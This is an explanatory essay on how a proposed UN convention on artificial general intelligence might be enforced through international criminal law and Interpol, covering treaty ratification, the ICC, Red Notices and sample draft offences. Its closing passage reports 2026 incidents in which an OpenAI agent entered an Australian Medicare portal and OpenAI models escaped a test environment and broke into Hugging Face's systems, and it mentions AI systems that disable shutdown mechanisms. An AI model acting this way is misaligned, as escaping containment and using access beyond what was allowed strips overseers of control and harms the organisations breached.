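# Enforcing a UN Convention on Artificial General Intelligence through International Criminal Law and Interpol

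## What are a UN convention, international criminal law and Interpol?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Some researchers and former diplomats want the United Nations to adopt a treaty on it. In 2023, an anonymous respondent from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations suggested how to enforce one, saying that a UN convention on AGI should "empower international criminal law and Interpol". No such convention exists, and no adopted text defines the crime it would punish. Judging the idea requires knowing how a treaty comes to bind a state, the two things lawyers mean by international criminal law, and what Interpol does.

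### What counts as AGI

The proposal appeared in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), by The Millennium Project, a non-profit that studies the future. Its researchers defined AGI as a "general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code, and act autonomously" on new and complex problems, with strategies as good as a person's or better. They distinguished it from artificial narrow intelligence, the systems of 2023 with more limited purposes, and from artificial superintelligence, an AGI that has become independent of people and develops its own goals without their understanding or control.

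A broader definition followed two years later. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) is an advisory body made up of the Assembly's former presidents, and it cannot bind anyone. A record fourteen of them met in April 2025, according to UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), and received a report from an expert panel under Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project. The panel defined AGI as systems that can match or surpass human intelligence "across a broad range of tasks", according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The summary in the Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), uses the phrase "diverse cognitive tasks" instead. Neither wording requires the system to edit its own code or act autonomously.

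That is a little odd, because the panel's mandate, the Council's Seoul Declaration of 2024, had used the older test. *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on David Wood's blog dw2 (2025), reproduces the declaration. In it, the former presidents conceded that there was "no universally accepted definition of AGI" but wrote that most experts agreed on defining it as an AI that can learn, edit its code and act autonomously. Glenn returned to code-editing in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, published by The Club of Rome in November 2025.

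By May 2026, Glenn had turned the two definitions into successive stages. In his slides for the Council, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2026) applied the broad definition to "early AGI" and remarked that some people say AGI has already arrived by this test. The narrower definition became "mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly. He thought this could come in two to five years, though the slide includes no evidence for that estimate. The difference matters for a criminal ban because a treaty using the broad definition might outlaw systems that companies already sell, while one using the narrower definition would not yet outlaw any existing system if Glenn's dating is right.

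Other bodies' definitions differ mostly over how much a system must be able to do. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the usual test as "the full range of cognitive tasks". *AGI*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says "the vast majority" of them. It also quotes a 1997 definition from the field of international security, based on whether AI could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. A defence lawyer could exploit the differences between "diverse", "vast majority" and "full" to dispute whether a system is AGI.

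None of these is a legal definition, and no treaty contains one. Glenn complained in his Club of Rome article that the UN's resolutions on AI, the AI laws of the EU and China, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty all fail to address AGI. He is right that none of them treats AGI as a separate category. Their general rules on AI systems would presumably cover an AGI too, but they give a court no way to distinguish AGI from everything else, which it would need to do to convict anyone of building AGI.

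### How states make a UN convention

A convention is a treaty, usually one that many states join. The UN has no legislature. Its General Assembly can make recommendations and call states together to negotiate, but a treaty binds a state because that state has accepted it. The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), followed this usual process.

A UN convention begins when the General Assembly passes a resolution that sets up a negotiating committee or calls a conference. Delegates then negotiate the text, often for years. Adoption ends the negotiation and fixes the wording. According to a public booklet by the ICC (2020), 120 states adopted the Rome Statute on 17 July 1998. The vote alone did not make any of them a party to it.

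Each government then decides whether to sign. A state that signs declares that it intends to join and should do nothing in the meantime to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the duties in the text do not apply to it yet. They apply after the state ratifies the treaty by formally confirming its consent, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. Tajikistan signed the Rome Statute in 1998 and ratified it in 2000, according to Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel signed it but never ratified it.

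The last step is entry into force, and the treaty's own text sets the threshold. The Rome Statute needed sixty ratifications and came into force on 1 July 2002, four years after its adoption. A treaty can also require ratification by particular states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 such states, and it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it. The drafters of an AGI convention would have to decide whether to require ratification by the countries with the leading developers. Without those countries the treaty might achieve little, but requiring them would let any one of them block it.

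In May 2026 an AGI convention did not yet have a mandate. The expert panel had recommended a General Assembly session on AGI, and a year later Glenn still listed a request for one among his discussion points. He also listed a draft treaty that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, was working on. He passed on a message from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the UN's scientific panel on AI. That panel has no working group on AGI, and some of its members resist giving space to the more hypothetical dangers, including loss of control.

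A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. *ICC basics*, a guide from the Coalition for the ICC, a group that supports the court, calls the Rome Statute an "opt-in treaty". States can also withdraw. Tajikistan gave notice on 20 November 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. Under the Statute's withdrawal clause, it keeps the obligations that arose while it was a member, as Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) explains. The main way around consent is through the UN Security Council, which can make decisions that bind every UN member and has used that power to refer the situations in Darfur and Libya to the ICC.

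A treaty of this kind also places its duties on governments. A researcher or chief executive could go to prison under an AGI convention only if a state passed a statute making the conduct a crime, or if an international court had direct power over individuals.

Glenn's panel asked for a framework convention, a looser instrument in which states agree first on aims and institutions and leave the detailed duties to later agreements, often protocols. The climate treaties developed this way. The United Nations' *Handover Report from PGA 70* (2016) places the Paris Agreement "under" the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which states had adopted more than twenty years earlier. For AGI, the panel had in mind shared objectives, "flexible protocols", tiers of risk with measures ranging from standards and licensing to joint research facilities, and "red lines or tripwires" on development. Its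 four recommendations, as Wood reproduces them, do not include any crimes, courts or police role.

To fit the 2023 proposal into such a framework, a drafter would therefore have to add the criminal provisions, most likely as a protocol. States normally ratify each protocol separately, so a government could join the framework and take part in its meetings but decline to ratify the protocol under which its own citizens might face trial.

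### The two meanings of international criminal law

In its narrow sense, international criminal law covers the core international crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Individuals are answerable for these crimes under international law, even if their own country's law permits them, and an international court can try the accused. The Nuremberg trials after the Second World War are the best-known early example.

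Lawyers also use the term "international criminal law" more widely, to include transnational crimes. For these crimes, a treaty obliges each state party to make certain conduct a crime in its own law and to punish it in its own courts. Hijacking and drug trafficking are standard examples. The country where a hijacked plane lands, rather than an international court, tries the hijacker or sends the suspect to another country that will. Many treaties require one or the other (the extradite-or-prosecute duty). The UN General Assembly resolution *Cooperation between the United Nations and the International Criminal Police Organization (INTERPOL)* (December 2024) lists migrant smuggling, piracy, money-laundering, illicit trafficking in nuclear and biological materials, and the criminal misuse of information and communications technologies, among other transnational crimes.

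Suppose a company secretly trains a forbidden system in one country and its chief scientist then flies to another. If the AGI offence were a core international crime, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor could ask its judges for a warrant, but only if states had first amended the Rome Statute to add the offence. If it were a transnational crime, police at the airport would hold the scientist under their own country's law, and that country would either bring the case before its own courts or extradite the scientist.

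The 2023 proposal does not say whether it means a new core crime or a transnational crime, a choice that affects who would prosecute and how readily states would agree. A new core crime is attractive because prosecution would not depend on the developer's home government, but the governments that host the leading developers would probably resist it for the same reason. A transnational crime would need no new court and would follow a pattern that states have accepted many times, but it would leave much of the enforcement to governments that may own, fund or depend on the companies.

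The mention of Interpol weakly suggests that the respondent had transnational crime in mind, because most of Interpol's work is between national police forces. But according to INTERPOL's *Red Notices*, a country or an international tribunal may seek a fugitive, so Interpol could assist under either model.

### The International Criminal Court

The ICC is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals. It is independent of the UN, unlike the International Court of Justice in the same city, which is a UN organ that settles disputes between states. The ICC has jurisdiction over the four core crimes, according to its public guide, *The crimes*, and building an AI system is not in itself any of them. Under the rule of complementarity, the court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Its judges can impose up to thirty years in prison, or life in exceptional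 cases. It has no police force, so it depends on states to arrest suspects and bring them to The Hague, and a trial cannot start until the suspect appears. In November 2026 it had 125 member states, seven of which had begun to withdraw, according to Israel National News. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, are not members. Since July 2026 the American government has also pressed members to leave, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*.

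### Interpol

Interpol, the International Criminal Police Organization, dates from 1923 and has 196 member countries. It says it helps their police forces cooperate by running a secure communications network, keeping databases of records such as fingerprints and stolen passports, and offering forensic support and training. A General Secretariat in Lyon handles the daily work, and all the members meet once a year in a General Assembly to make decisions. Police officials in each country run a National Central Bureau, which links their forces to Lyon and to the other bureaus. Interpol's constitution bars it from political, military, religious and racial matters.

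Interpol has no officers who cross borders and make arrests, though many people believe it does. Zivla (2026), a lawyer who specialises in Interpol's notices, blames both the media and the public for the idea that it is an international police force. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that Interpol "does not have its own law enforcement agents". National police make every arrest, under national law, and according to INTERPOL's *Information for journalists* they do not always tell Interpol about it. Interpol occasionally sends Incident Response Teams to cross-border operations or large public events, as Fair Trials' *Information and Toolkits* notes, and this may add to the misunderstanding. Those teams assist the local police and have no powers of arrest.

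Interpol can circulate a Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to locate a person and provisionally arrest them. A court or judicial authority in the requesting country must already have issued a warrant or order. Interpol cannot compel any country to act on the notice, and each country decides what legal weight to give it. The effects can still be serious. Zivla lists visa refusals, trouble with banks and the loss of professional standing, all of which may happen before any judge in the country where the person is staying has looked at the case. Some states, she writes, treat a Red Notice as sufficient ground for provisional arrest. The United States does not, because a notice alone fails to meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements for arrest. A developer wanted on an AGI charge could therefore be arrested on arrival in one country but not in another, on the basis of the same notice.

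## Who proposed this, and what exactly did they say?

The 2023 proposal is one person's reply to a questionnaire. The Millennium Project's steering committee wrote 22 unsettled questions about governing AGI and chose 55 experts and "thought leaders" from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the EU and Russia, who could each answer as many as they liked. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this first phase. *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), The Millennium Project's press release for the results, is dated 22 August.

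The Project's researchers interviewed some of the 55 and received written answers from others. For the rest, they collected statements those people had already put online, so someone named in the report, such as Elon Musk, may never have seen the questions. The researchers printed the answers under each question and left rating the ideas to a second phase.

Question 15, in the part of the report on control, was about what enforcement powers would make a UN convention on AGI effective. Seven people answered, and the report identifies one of them only as "Anonymous, China Institute of Contemporary International Relations".

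### The wording of the proposal

In a three-sentence answer to Question 15, the respondent proposed that the convention "should empower international criminal law and Interpol", which could then take charge of enforcing international laws with the backing of governments. The respondent also recommended "AI4good studies", presumably research into socially useful AI, and "some bottom lines" linked to a treaty or law. Chinese officials and academics often use "bottom line" for a limit that nobody may cross, so the respondent probably meant red lines. Finally, the respondent wanted technical bodies such as the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write standards that the convention could include.

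Question 16 was about how to stop organised criminals and terrorists from using AGI. The respondent repeated the same three points, in the same order and in smoother English. This time the advice was to "involve governments in this treaty and relate it to international criminal law and Interpol". To "relate" a treaty to Interpol is much weaker than to "empower" Interpol. The UN's convention against transnational organised crime already mentions Interpol as a channel for urgent requests between states, and an AGI convention could do the same without giving Interpol any new power.

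The second answer also makes it unclear who the criminals would be. Under Question 15, the offender is whoever breaks the convention, most likely a developer or a government, while under Question 16 it is a gang or terrorist group that uses an AGI to do things that are mostly illegal already. Interpol's ordinary work fits the second case far better. The respondent offered the same remedy for both, so it is hard to tell whether they had thought much about prosecuting people for building AGI, which is the harder and newer part of the idea.

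The wording of the first answer is also a problem, because international criminal law is a body of rules and cannot be responsible for enforcing anything. Read literally, the answer leaves the responsibility with Interpol, which has no agents to do the job. The respondent may have meant that courts would apply the law and police forces would cooperate through Interpol, but did not mention courts. The answer is short and the respondent may have been writing in a second language, so it would be unwise to base a legal theory on the exact words.

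A drafter who took up the proposal would have to settle at least the following:

- What the crime is. The "bottom lines" are the nearest the respondent came to a prohibited act, but they gave no example of one and did not say that crossing one should be a crime.
- Which court would hear the case. Neither answer mentions the International Criminal Court, a new tribunal or national courts.
- Who could stand trial. It might be the engineer who trained the system, the executive who approved it, the official who paid for it or the person who misused it. The respondent did not say whether companies could be defendants.
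- What Interpol could do that it cannot do now. "Empower" might mean anything from more money for databases to agents with a right to enter a data centre.
- What support governments owe. They might have to make arrests and hand over evidence, or only refrain from getting in the way.

The respondent also gave no reasons. Neither answer explains why prosecution would work better than inspections, fines or export controls, or why a government with a leading AI company would agree to it.

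### Why the answer is not China's position

The institute, whose English name is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, is a large foreign-policy think tank in Beijing. Scholars outside China generally describe it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. Because of this reported link, a reader might be tempted to take the answer as a hint of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

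The anonymous response does not establish China's position. The Millennium Project was collecting the views of individuals, and nothing in its report indicates that the respondent's institute approved this one. The respondent could be a department head or a junior researcher, and because they are anonymous, nobody can ask them what they meant or hold them to it later. China states its positions on AI under its own name, in foreign ministry statements or votes at the UN.

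In another anonymous answer to the same question, a retired specialist from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said that enforcement powers should extend to invading a country. Nobody would report this as OECD policy, and the answer from Beijing should not be reported as official policy either.

### How the other experts answered

None of the other six respondents to Question 15 proposed criminal prosecution. Most wanted some kind of regulator or doubted that enforcement could work at all.

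Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at UNICRI, the UN's research institute on crime and justice, started with verification. He wrote that any "realistically enforceable" convention would need a well-designed mechanism for building trust and checking compliance. He also cited a joint UNICRI and Interpol instrument on the responsible use of AI by law enforcement, which he said numerous countries had begun to implement. This example does not amount to support for the proposal, because the instrument concerns how police officers use AI and gives them no role in controlling who builds it.

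Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute, part of the Chinese technology company, described something closer to a product-safety regulator. It would set audit standards for AGI algorithms, certify those that pass and enforce the standards through "inspections, fines, and sanctions". The enforcement steps are clearer than in the criminal proposal. An auditor would find a breach and the regulator would impose a penalty, without anyone having to prove in a criminal court that a particular person intended to break the rules. But Yang did not say who would give an international regulator the power to fine a company, and the criminal proposal has a similar gap.

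Any enforcement scheme must settle whose rules apply when a system built in one country is used in another. Juan Del Ser, of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, came closer to addressing this. He wanted monitoring, globally valid audit certificates and a way to hold the system's owner to account, with powers that apply in every country where people use the system. Karl Schroeder, a Canadian science fiction writer, saw no credible way to control AI through software. He suggested that participating countries require a tamper-proof chip in all AI hardware. The chip would add fixed goals to those the developer had chosen. Ben Goertzel, the head of the AI company SingularityNET, thought that real control would require totalitarian surveillance.

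Question 16 drew ten answers, and a few came closer to the Chinese respondent's view. Yang wanted new international legal frameworks, coordination between law enforcement agencies, and penalties for people who break restrictions on the sale and use of AGI. The retired OECD specialist worried that doomsday cults might try to build a superintelligence on purpose. The specialist wrote that policing access to the means of doing so "may become the most important aspect of international crime prevention". Beridze described training that UNICRI and Interpol give to police on how criminals might use AI. These experts saw some role for the police, but only the Chinese respondent proposed enforcing the convention itself through criminal law and Interpol.

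### The Phase 2 survey

The idea was not part of the Project's thinking before 2023. Its slides from October 2021 listed seven possible models for governing AGI, including an agency with enforcement powers, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization, and technical standards that would influence what countries buy from one another (The Millennium Project, 2021). The slides mentioned courts only as a source of "ad hoc legal rulings in different countries", which, together with national sanctions and insurance premiums, would support a looser system of coordinating committees.

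The Project did not take up the idea afterwards either. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes the second phase, a "Real-Time Delphi". In an ordinary Delphi survey, experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views before each new round. The real-time version has no rounds, so participants could return as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023 to read other people's comments and revise their own.

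In total, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Project recruited them through its national branches and other contacts, so the results reflect the views of an interested network and don't represent experts in general, let alone governments. Of the participants, 39% were from Europe and 3% from Africa. The published list of names includes Yang and Schroeder from the first phase, but no one with a stated affiliation to the Chinese institute.

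Participants rated 41 possible requirements for a system of AGI governance on a scale that went up to 10. The Project reported the share who gave each one a 9 or a 10. These are the results that bear most directly on enforcement:

| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| Human and automatic means to turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules | 70% |
| Compliance with a potential UN convention on AGI | 57% |
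| Unscheduled inspections and tests by authorised third parties | 47% |
| Clear national liability laws for what an AGI does | 40% |
| Ability to regulate or intercept the chips and electricity of "serious repeat offenders" | 38% |
| Lessons from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

The 57% for a UN convention shows support only for the principle that AGI developers should comply with a treaty, because the convention had no text. Someone who wanted it to rely on criminal trials could give the same rating as someone who wanted only audits. The 28% for learning from arms control is the lowest figure for any of the 41 requirements. It seems at odds with Beridze's view that verification is the key, although participants outside the 28% might still have given the item a fairly high rating, such as 7 or 8.

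The measure against "repeat offenders" is closer to a trade restriction than to a criminal penalty, despite the wording, since it would deny a developer chips and power without putting anyone on trial. One participant still objected that it lay outside the UN's charter and would need "a significant expansion of international policing powers". If that objection holds for stopping a shipment of chips, it would apply at least as strongly to an international police force with powers to arrest the buyers.

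None of the 41 requirements mentions prosecution, a criminal court or Interpol, so participants could not rate the 2023 proposal, and its absence from the results does not mean they rejected it. The survey's wording also steered participants toward a different approach, because four of the six questions about requirements concerned a UN agency that would certify national licensing of non-military AGI. Participants who preferred criminal law, or who thought military systems were the main danger, could say so only in the comments.

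The remaining six questions, 7 to 12, dealt with models of global governance. The Project offered five of them and asked how effective each would be:

- A body of governments, companies and others, working with narrow AI systems that would carry out particular tasks of oversight. This did best, with 51% rating its effectiveness high or very high.
- A UN AGI agency that would share some of its functions with the ITU, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme (47%).
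- A decentralised AGI that no one owns (45%).
- A limited number of computing centres, under international supervision, that would hold all the most powerful AI chips (42%).
- A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI (41%).

None of the models includes a criminal court, and Interpol does not appear in any of the answers.

The survey comes nearest to the proposal in Question 12, which let people describe a model of their own. One participant, who doubted that the UN was equipped to monitor and enforce rules worldwide, suggested "some kind of international review court" for the most damaging violations. It could impose sanctions or seek compensation, so it sounds more like a tribunal for disputes and damages than a criminal court. Another participant liked the way aviation is regulated, where each country has its own licences, inspections and penalties, the UN coordinates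 them, and the authorities sometimes arrest pilots. This is close to the transnational-crime model, but the participant was mainly interested in testing and licensing, and mentioned arrest in passing.

The Millennium Project acknowledged in its summary that participants disagreed about how much power a UN agency could or should have. Some pointed out that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. Most, it reported, still thought some global governance was necessary, "with national enforcement and licensing requirements" and audits. A drafter could add criminal penalties to that scheme, because a country that requires a licence can also punish people who work without one. But the summary's list of tasks for governments includes national liability laws, inspections and checks on staff, and no criminal offence.

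### From the open letter to the report for the UN

On 9 September 2024, The Millennium Project and two other futures organisations wrote to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the UN General Assembly. The Project's announcement, *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), says the signatories included 230 political, business and academic leaders. They wanted a special session on AGI and a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. The treaty could lead to a specialised agency. The announcement also calls for national licensing and UN coordination, but doesn't mention crimes or police. The AGI section would be an obvious place for criminal provisions, though a court would then have to decide in every case which section applied.

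The former Assembly presidents' expert panel was the next step, and the first with a formal link to the UN. Its nine members began meeting online in January 2025. Glenn presented their work in Bratislava that April. Glenn (2025) recalled in *Mini Trip report* that one former president wanted an extra paragraph on how the work related to other UN initiatives. The Council's declaration "welcomes the interim report". Slovakia then asked the UN to circulate the declaration as an Assembly document, as the covering letter from UNCPGA's Bratislava meeting shows. This brought the panel's work to governments' attention without requiring any of them to endorse it. The panel had submitted its final report to the President of the General Assembly by late May, according to The Millennium Project.

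The panel made four recommendations for a General Assembly session on AGI to consider:

1. A global observatory that would follow research relevant to AGI and give governments early warnings.
2. An international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI.
3. The framework convention, with its tiers of risk and its red lines.
4. A study of whether a UN AGI agency is feasible. The panel noted that people had suggested something like the IAEA, but thought AGI far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

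In the English text that dw2 reproduces, the second has only one sentence under its heading, about the need for robust governance, and the panel had already used that sentence earlier in the report. This looks like an editing mistake. Glenn explains the missing part in his later slides, where he says certification would cover the security, development and use of AGI, and would include checks that a system is under control and does not deceive people.

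The full text is also available in Dutch, as UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*. It contains no proposal for criminal enforcement, though it warns that terrorists and organised criminals could use AGI to attack power grids or banks. The panel listed intellectual property, liability, human rights and sovereignty as areas of law that AGI might overwhelm, but not criminal law. It wanted the UN to build an international legal framework and create incentives for compliance. The conclusion calls for an inclusive, transparent and "enforceable" (*afdwingbaar*) framework, but the text never explains who would enforce it or how.

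The omission is only weak evidence that the panel disliked the idea, because its instructions were to raise awareness and identify risks, and the body of the report is about seven pages long. But panel members José Jaime Villalobos, who has a doctorate in international law, and Renan Araujo, a lawyer, presumably knew that a treaty can require states to punish individuals.

The "red lines" in the third recommendation resemble the "bottom lines" in the Chinese respondent's 2023 answer, but nothing in the report supports a direct link. Red lines had become a common demand by 2025, and the panel's footnotes on them cite an international dialogue on AI safety in Beijing and a World Economic Forum article, not the Project's first-phase report.

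### Glenn's book and the 2026 briefing

If the proposal survived, it was most likely in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), a book published that August that reuses the material from both phases. Glenn organised the first part around the views of the same 55 experts. Chapter 14 takes its title from Question 15, on the enforcement powers that a UN convention would need, and is about three pages long. Chapter 15 does the same for Question 16, on organised crime and terrorism. The Chinese respondent's answers may well appear in both chapters as one expert's opinion among several, much as they did in 2023.

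Glenn's own conclusions are better evidence of whether he adopted the idea. The headings in the last part of his book cover next steps, the structure of a UN AGI agency and a long list of actions on the future of work. None refers to criminal law or the police. In an article about the book for The Club of Rome, Glenn repeated the panel's four recommendations and compared the task with the nuclear arms race, in which shared fear led rivals to make agreements. That comparison supports treaties between states but gives no particular reason to prosecute individuals.

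Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), written outside the Project, looks to the ICC for lessons. It is the only published attempt to develop the criminal-law side that appeared alongside these documents.

In his May 2026 briefing to the former Assembly presidents, Glenn presented the same four recommendations, again without criminal enforcement, but two of his discussion points could reintroduce it. The first was that Villalobos was leading the work on the Future of Life Institute's draft treaty, although Glenn did not say whether it would contain any offences. Glenn also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, form a committee to write model legislation for licensing the development and use of AGI. A licensing law needs a penalty for people who ignore it. If parliaments made that penalty a prison sentence, they would create a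 national AGI offence without waiting for a UN convention, and the states that adopted the model would have similar offences on which to base extradition.

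## What would the crime be, and who could commit it?

Before a court could convict anyone of an AGI offence, the law would have to state what act it forbids, what the accused must have known or intended, and whether a company can be a defendant as well as a person. The principle of legality also requires that the crime exist in law, in terms people can understand, before anyone commits it. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must read the definition of a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

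### Which act to forbid

The obvious crime to define is building an AGI, but a developer's guilt would then often depend on a result that nobody knew at the time of the act, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. The Harvard Sussex Program's draft convention on biological and chemical weapons crimes would similarly criminalise making those weapons, but a chemist who makes nerve gas knows what it is. The defence could also dispute whether the model was an AGI, since there are competing definitions.

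If a treaty limited computing power, a prosecutor could prove a breach without showing what the system was able to do. Oscar Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, suggested in Opinio Juris that AGI might emerge only at a very large scale, in which case a treaty could cap the computing used to develop AI, the size of data centres or individual training runs. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a legal training run next year may produce a more capable system than an illegal one today.

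States could instead punish training an AI model without a licence, much as they punish flying a plane without one. The developer either had the licence or did not, and the regulator could revise the licence's technical conditions without changing the definition of the crime. However, a government that wanted its own companies to win could grant them every licence they asked for.

Evading inspection is the easiest of these acts to define, and it doesn't require a definition of AGI. It would cover hiding a data centre, falsifying the records of a training run or lying to an inspector, and people rarely do those things by accident. But the crime could apply only once inspections existed, and a convention that began with criminal law would not yet have any.

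The remaining option is to punish harm after it happens. Courts are used to this, and it would suit limited incidents such as a break-in or a fraud. But the treaty's supporters worry most about a system that nobody can control, and a trial might be of little use after such a system has caused harm.

### A threshold offence

The first sample draft combines a computing limit with a licence:

> A person commits an offence if they train an AI model, or order its training, with more than 10^26 computing operations in total, without a licence from a state party's AGI authority and knowing that the total exceeds or will exceed that number.

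The training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". Neither the order nor the Act made it a crime to exceed its threshold.

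This draft does well on legality because a developer can work out the total number of operations before starting a run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will reach 10^26 in about 29 days. The company would know roughly when its run would become illegal and could stop or apply for a licence.

A defence lawyer could still dispute how the operations are counted. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and, months later, uses another 6 × 10^25 to improve it. Neither stage crosses the limit alone, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 does. The words "in total" probably cover this, though a careful drafter would state it explicitly. The draft leaves open how to treat a small model trained on data generated by a large one, and whether a low-precision operation, which chips perform much faster, counts the same as a high-precision one. The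 treaty would need an annex with counting rules, and investigators would need a way to prove how much computing was used.

The limit would also need to fall as training became more efficient. If a technical committee could lower it, the committee would in effect be writing criminal law, which some constitutions reserve for parliament. Under the UN drug treaties, states parties punish trafficking in listed substances, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add to the lists by vote. An AGI convention could do the same, provided each new limit applied only after public notice and did not criminalize training runs that had already finished.

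A harder objection is that exceeding a numerical limit is not obviously immoral. Pearce conceded that people may reasonably see the crimes the ICC prosecutes as far more heinous than a developer pushing the boundaries of what is allowed. A long prison sentence would be hard to justify for an unlicensed training run that produced a harmless weather-forecasting model.

### An endangerment offence

The alternative is to describe the danger itself. The closest model is the proposed international crime of ecocide, or mass damage to the environment. The Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, convened twelve lawyers in late 2020 to define it. They agreed on a text in June 2021 and hoped that states would make ecocide the fifth crime in the Rome Statute. The foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows that those acts are substantially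 likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment.

The lawyers defined ecocide as a crime of endangerment, so a person who knowingly creates the danger is guilty even if the damage never happens. They pointed out that parts of the Rome Statute already work this way. Killers can be guilty of genocide without succeeding in destroying the group, and it is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will do excessive damage to nature. Endangerment is attractive for AGI because a court could act before the catastrophe.

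Adapted to AGI, the offence might read:

> A person commits an offence if they unlawfully or wantonly develop or operate an AI system, knowing there is a substantial likelihood that it will act outside human control and kill or seriously injure many people.

Defining the crime by a "substantial likelihood" of harm fits the fear behind the treaty much better than a numerical threshold does, and the definition would not become outdated when training became cheaper. But it fits poorly with the principle of legality, which requires crimes to be clearly defined, mainly because "substantial likelihood" is vague. Pearce cites an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, of a one-in-ten chance that AI with bad aims ends humanity within a century. Depending on whether one in ten counts as "substantial", the crime might cover every leading developer or perhaps nobody. Ord's figure also covers all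 AI over a hundred years, while a prosecutor would need evidence about the defendant's own system. Environmental experts can often point to what happened after earlier oil spills or forest clearances, but there are no past AGI disasters from which to calculate the odds.

The word "unlawfully" would be less useful in defining an AGI crime than it is for ecocide. The ecocide definition includes breaches of national law because international environmental law contains relatively few absolute prohibitions. International law has even fewer on AGI, and many countries have no national law on it either, so a developer could work in one of those countries.

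The ecocide lawyers defined "wantonly" as reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. They added this test to protect legitimate projects such as housing and transport links. An AI company that expects to cure diseases and make everyone richer could argue that these benefits are so large that even a serious risk was not clearly excessive. Removing the test would prevent this argument, but it would also remove the protection for useful work that carries some risk.

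Critics raised similar problems with ecocide. JURIST's *The Proposed Definition of "Ecocide"* (2021) notes that an earlier definition, by the British lawyer Polly Higgins, drew objections based on legality and state sovereignty. Opinio Juris' *A Tale of Two Definitions* (2023) says the 2021 definition should be strengthened in four areas, one of them its lack of a list of specific acts. An AGI convention could include such a list, covering acts like disabling a shutdown mechanism or continuing to run a system after it had escaped a test. The list would make the crime clearer, but it would miss any danger its drafters had not thought of.

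### What the developer must have known

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the standard the drafter picks may matter more than the choice of act. The table shows how four common standards would treat the danger from an AI system:

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | A developer who sincerely believed the system was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The developer wanted the harm | Not guilty |
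| Knowledge | The developer was practically certain of the harm | Not guilty |
| Recklessness | The developer saw a serious, unjustified risk and went ahead | Usually not guilty |
| Negligence | A reasonable developer would have seen the risk | Guilty if the belief was unreasonable |

Few people would build a system that they expected to kill them, so an offence based on intent or knowledge would rarely apply. The Rome Statute's default standard is close to knowledge. According to the Stop Ecocide Foundation, most judges and commentators read it to require awareness that the consequence is nearly certain. The ecocide lawyers thought this too narrow and chose the lower standard of recklessness, which they defined as awareness of a substantial likelihood.

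A recklessness standard would cover some AI executives, since several have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. But those executives usually deny the risk by adding that their own safeguards are good, or try to justify it by adding that a less careful rival would build the system if they stopped. A court might reject both defenses, but it would have to assess the executive's honesty and, for the second defense, the state of the AI race.

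The threshold offence avoids most of these problems. Prosecutors must prove that the developer knew the computing total, but they need not prove anything about danger. A developer who believes an unlicensed model is safe is still guilty, just as a skilled driver is guilty of driving without a licence.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

Two incidents in 2026 show how these standards might apply when an AI system does something its developer did not order. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In July, OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

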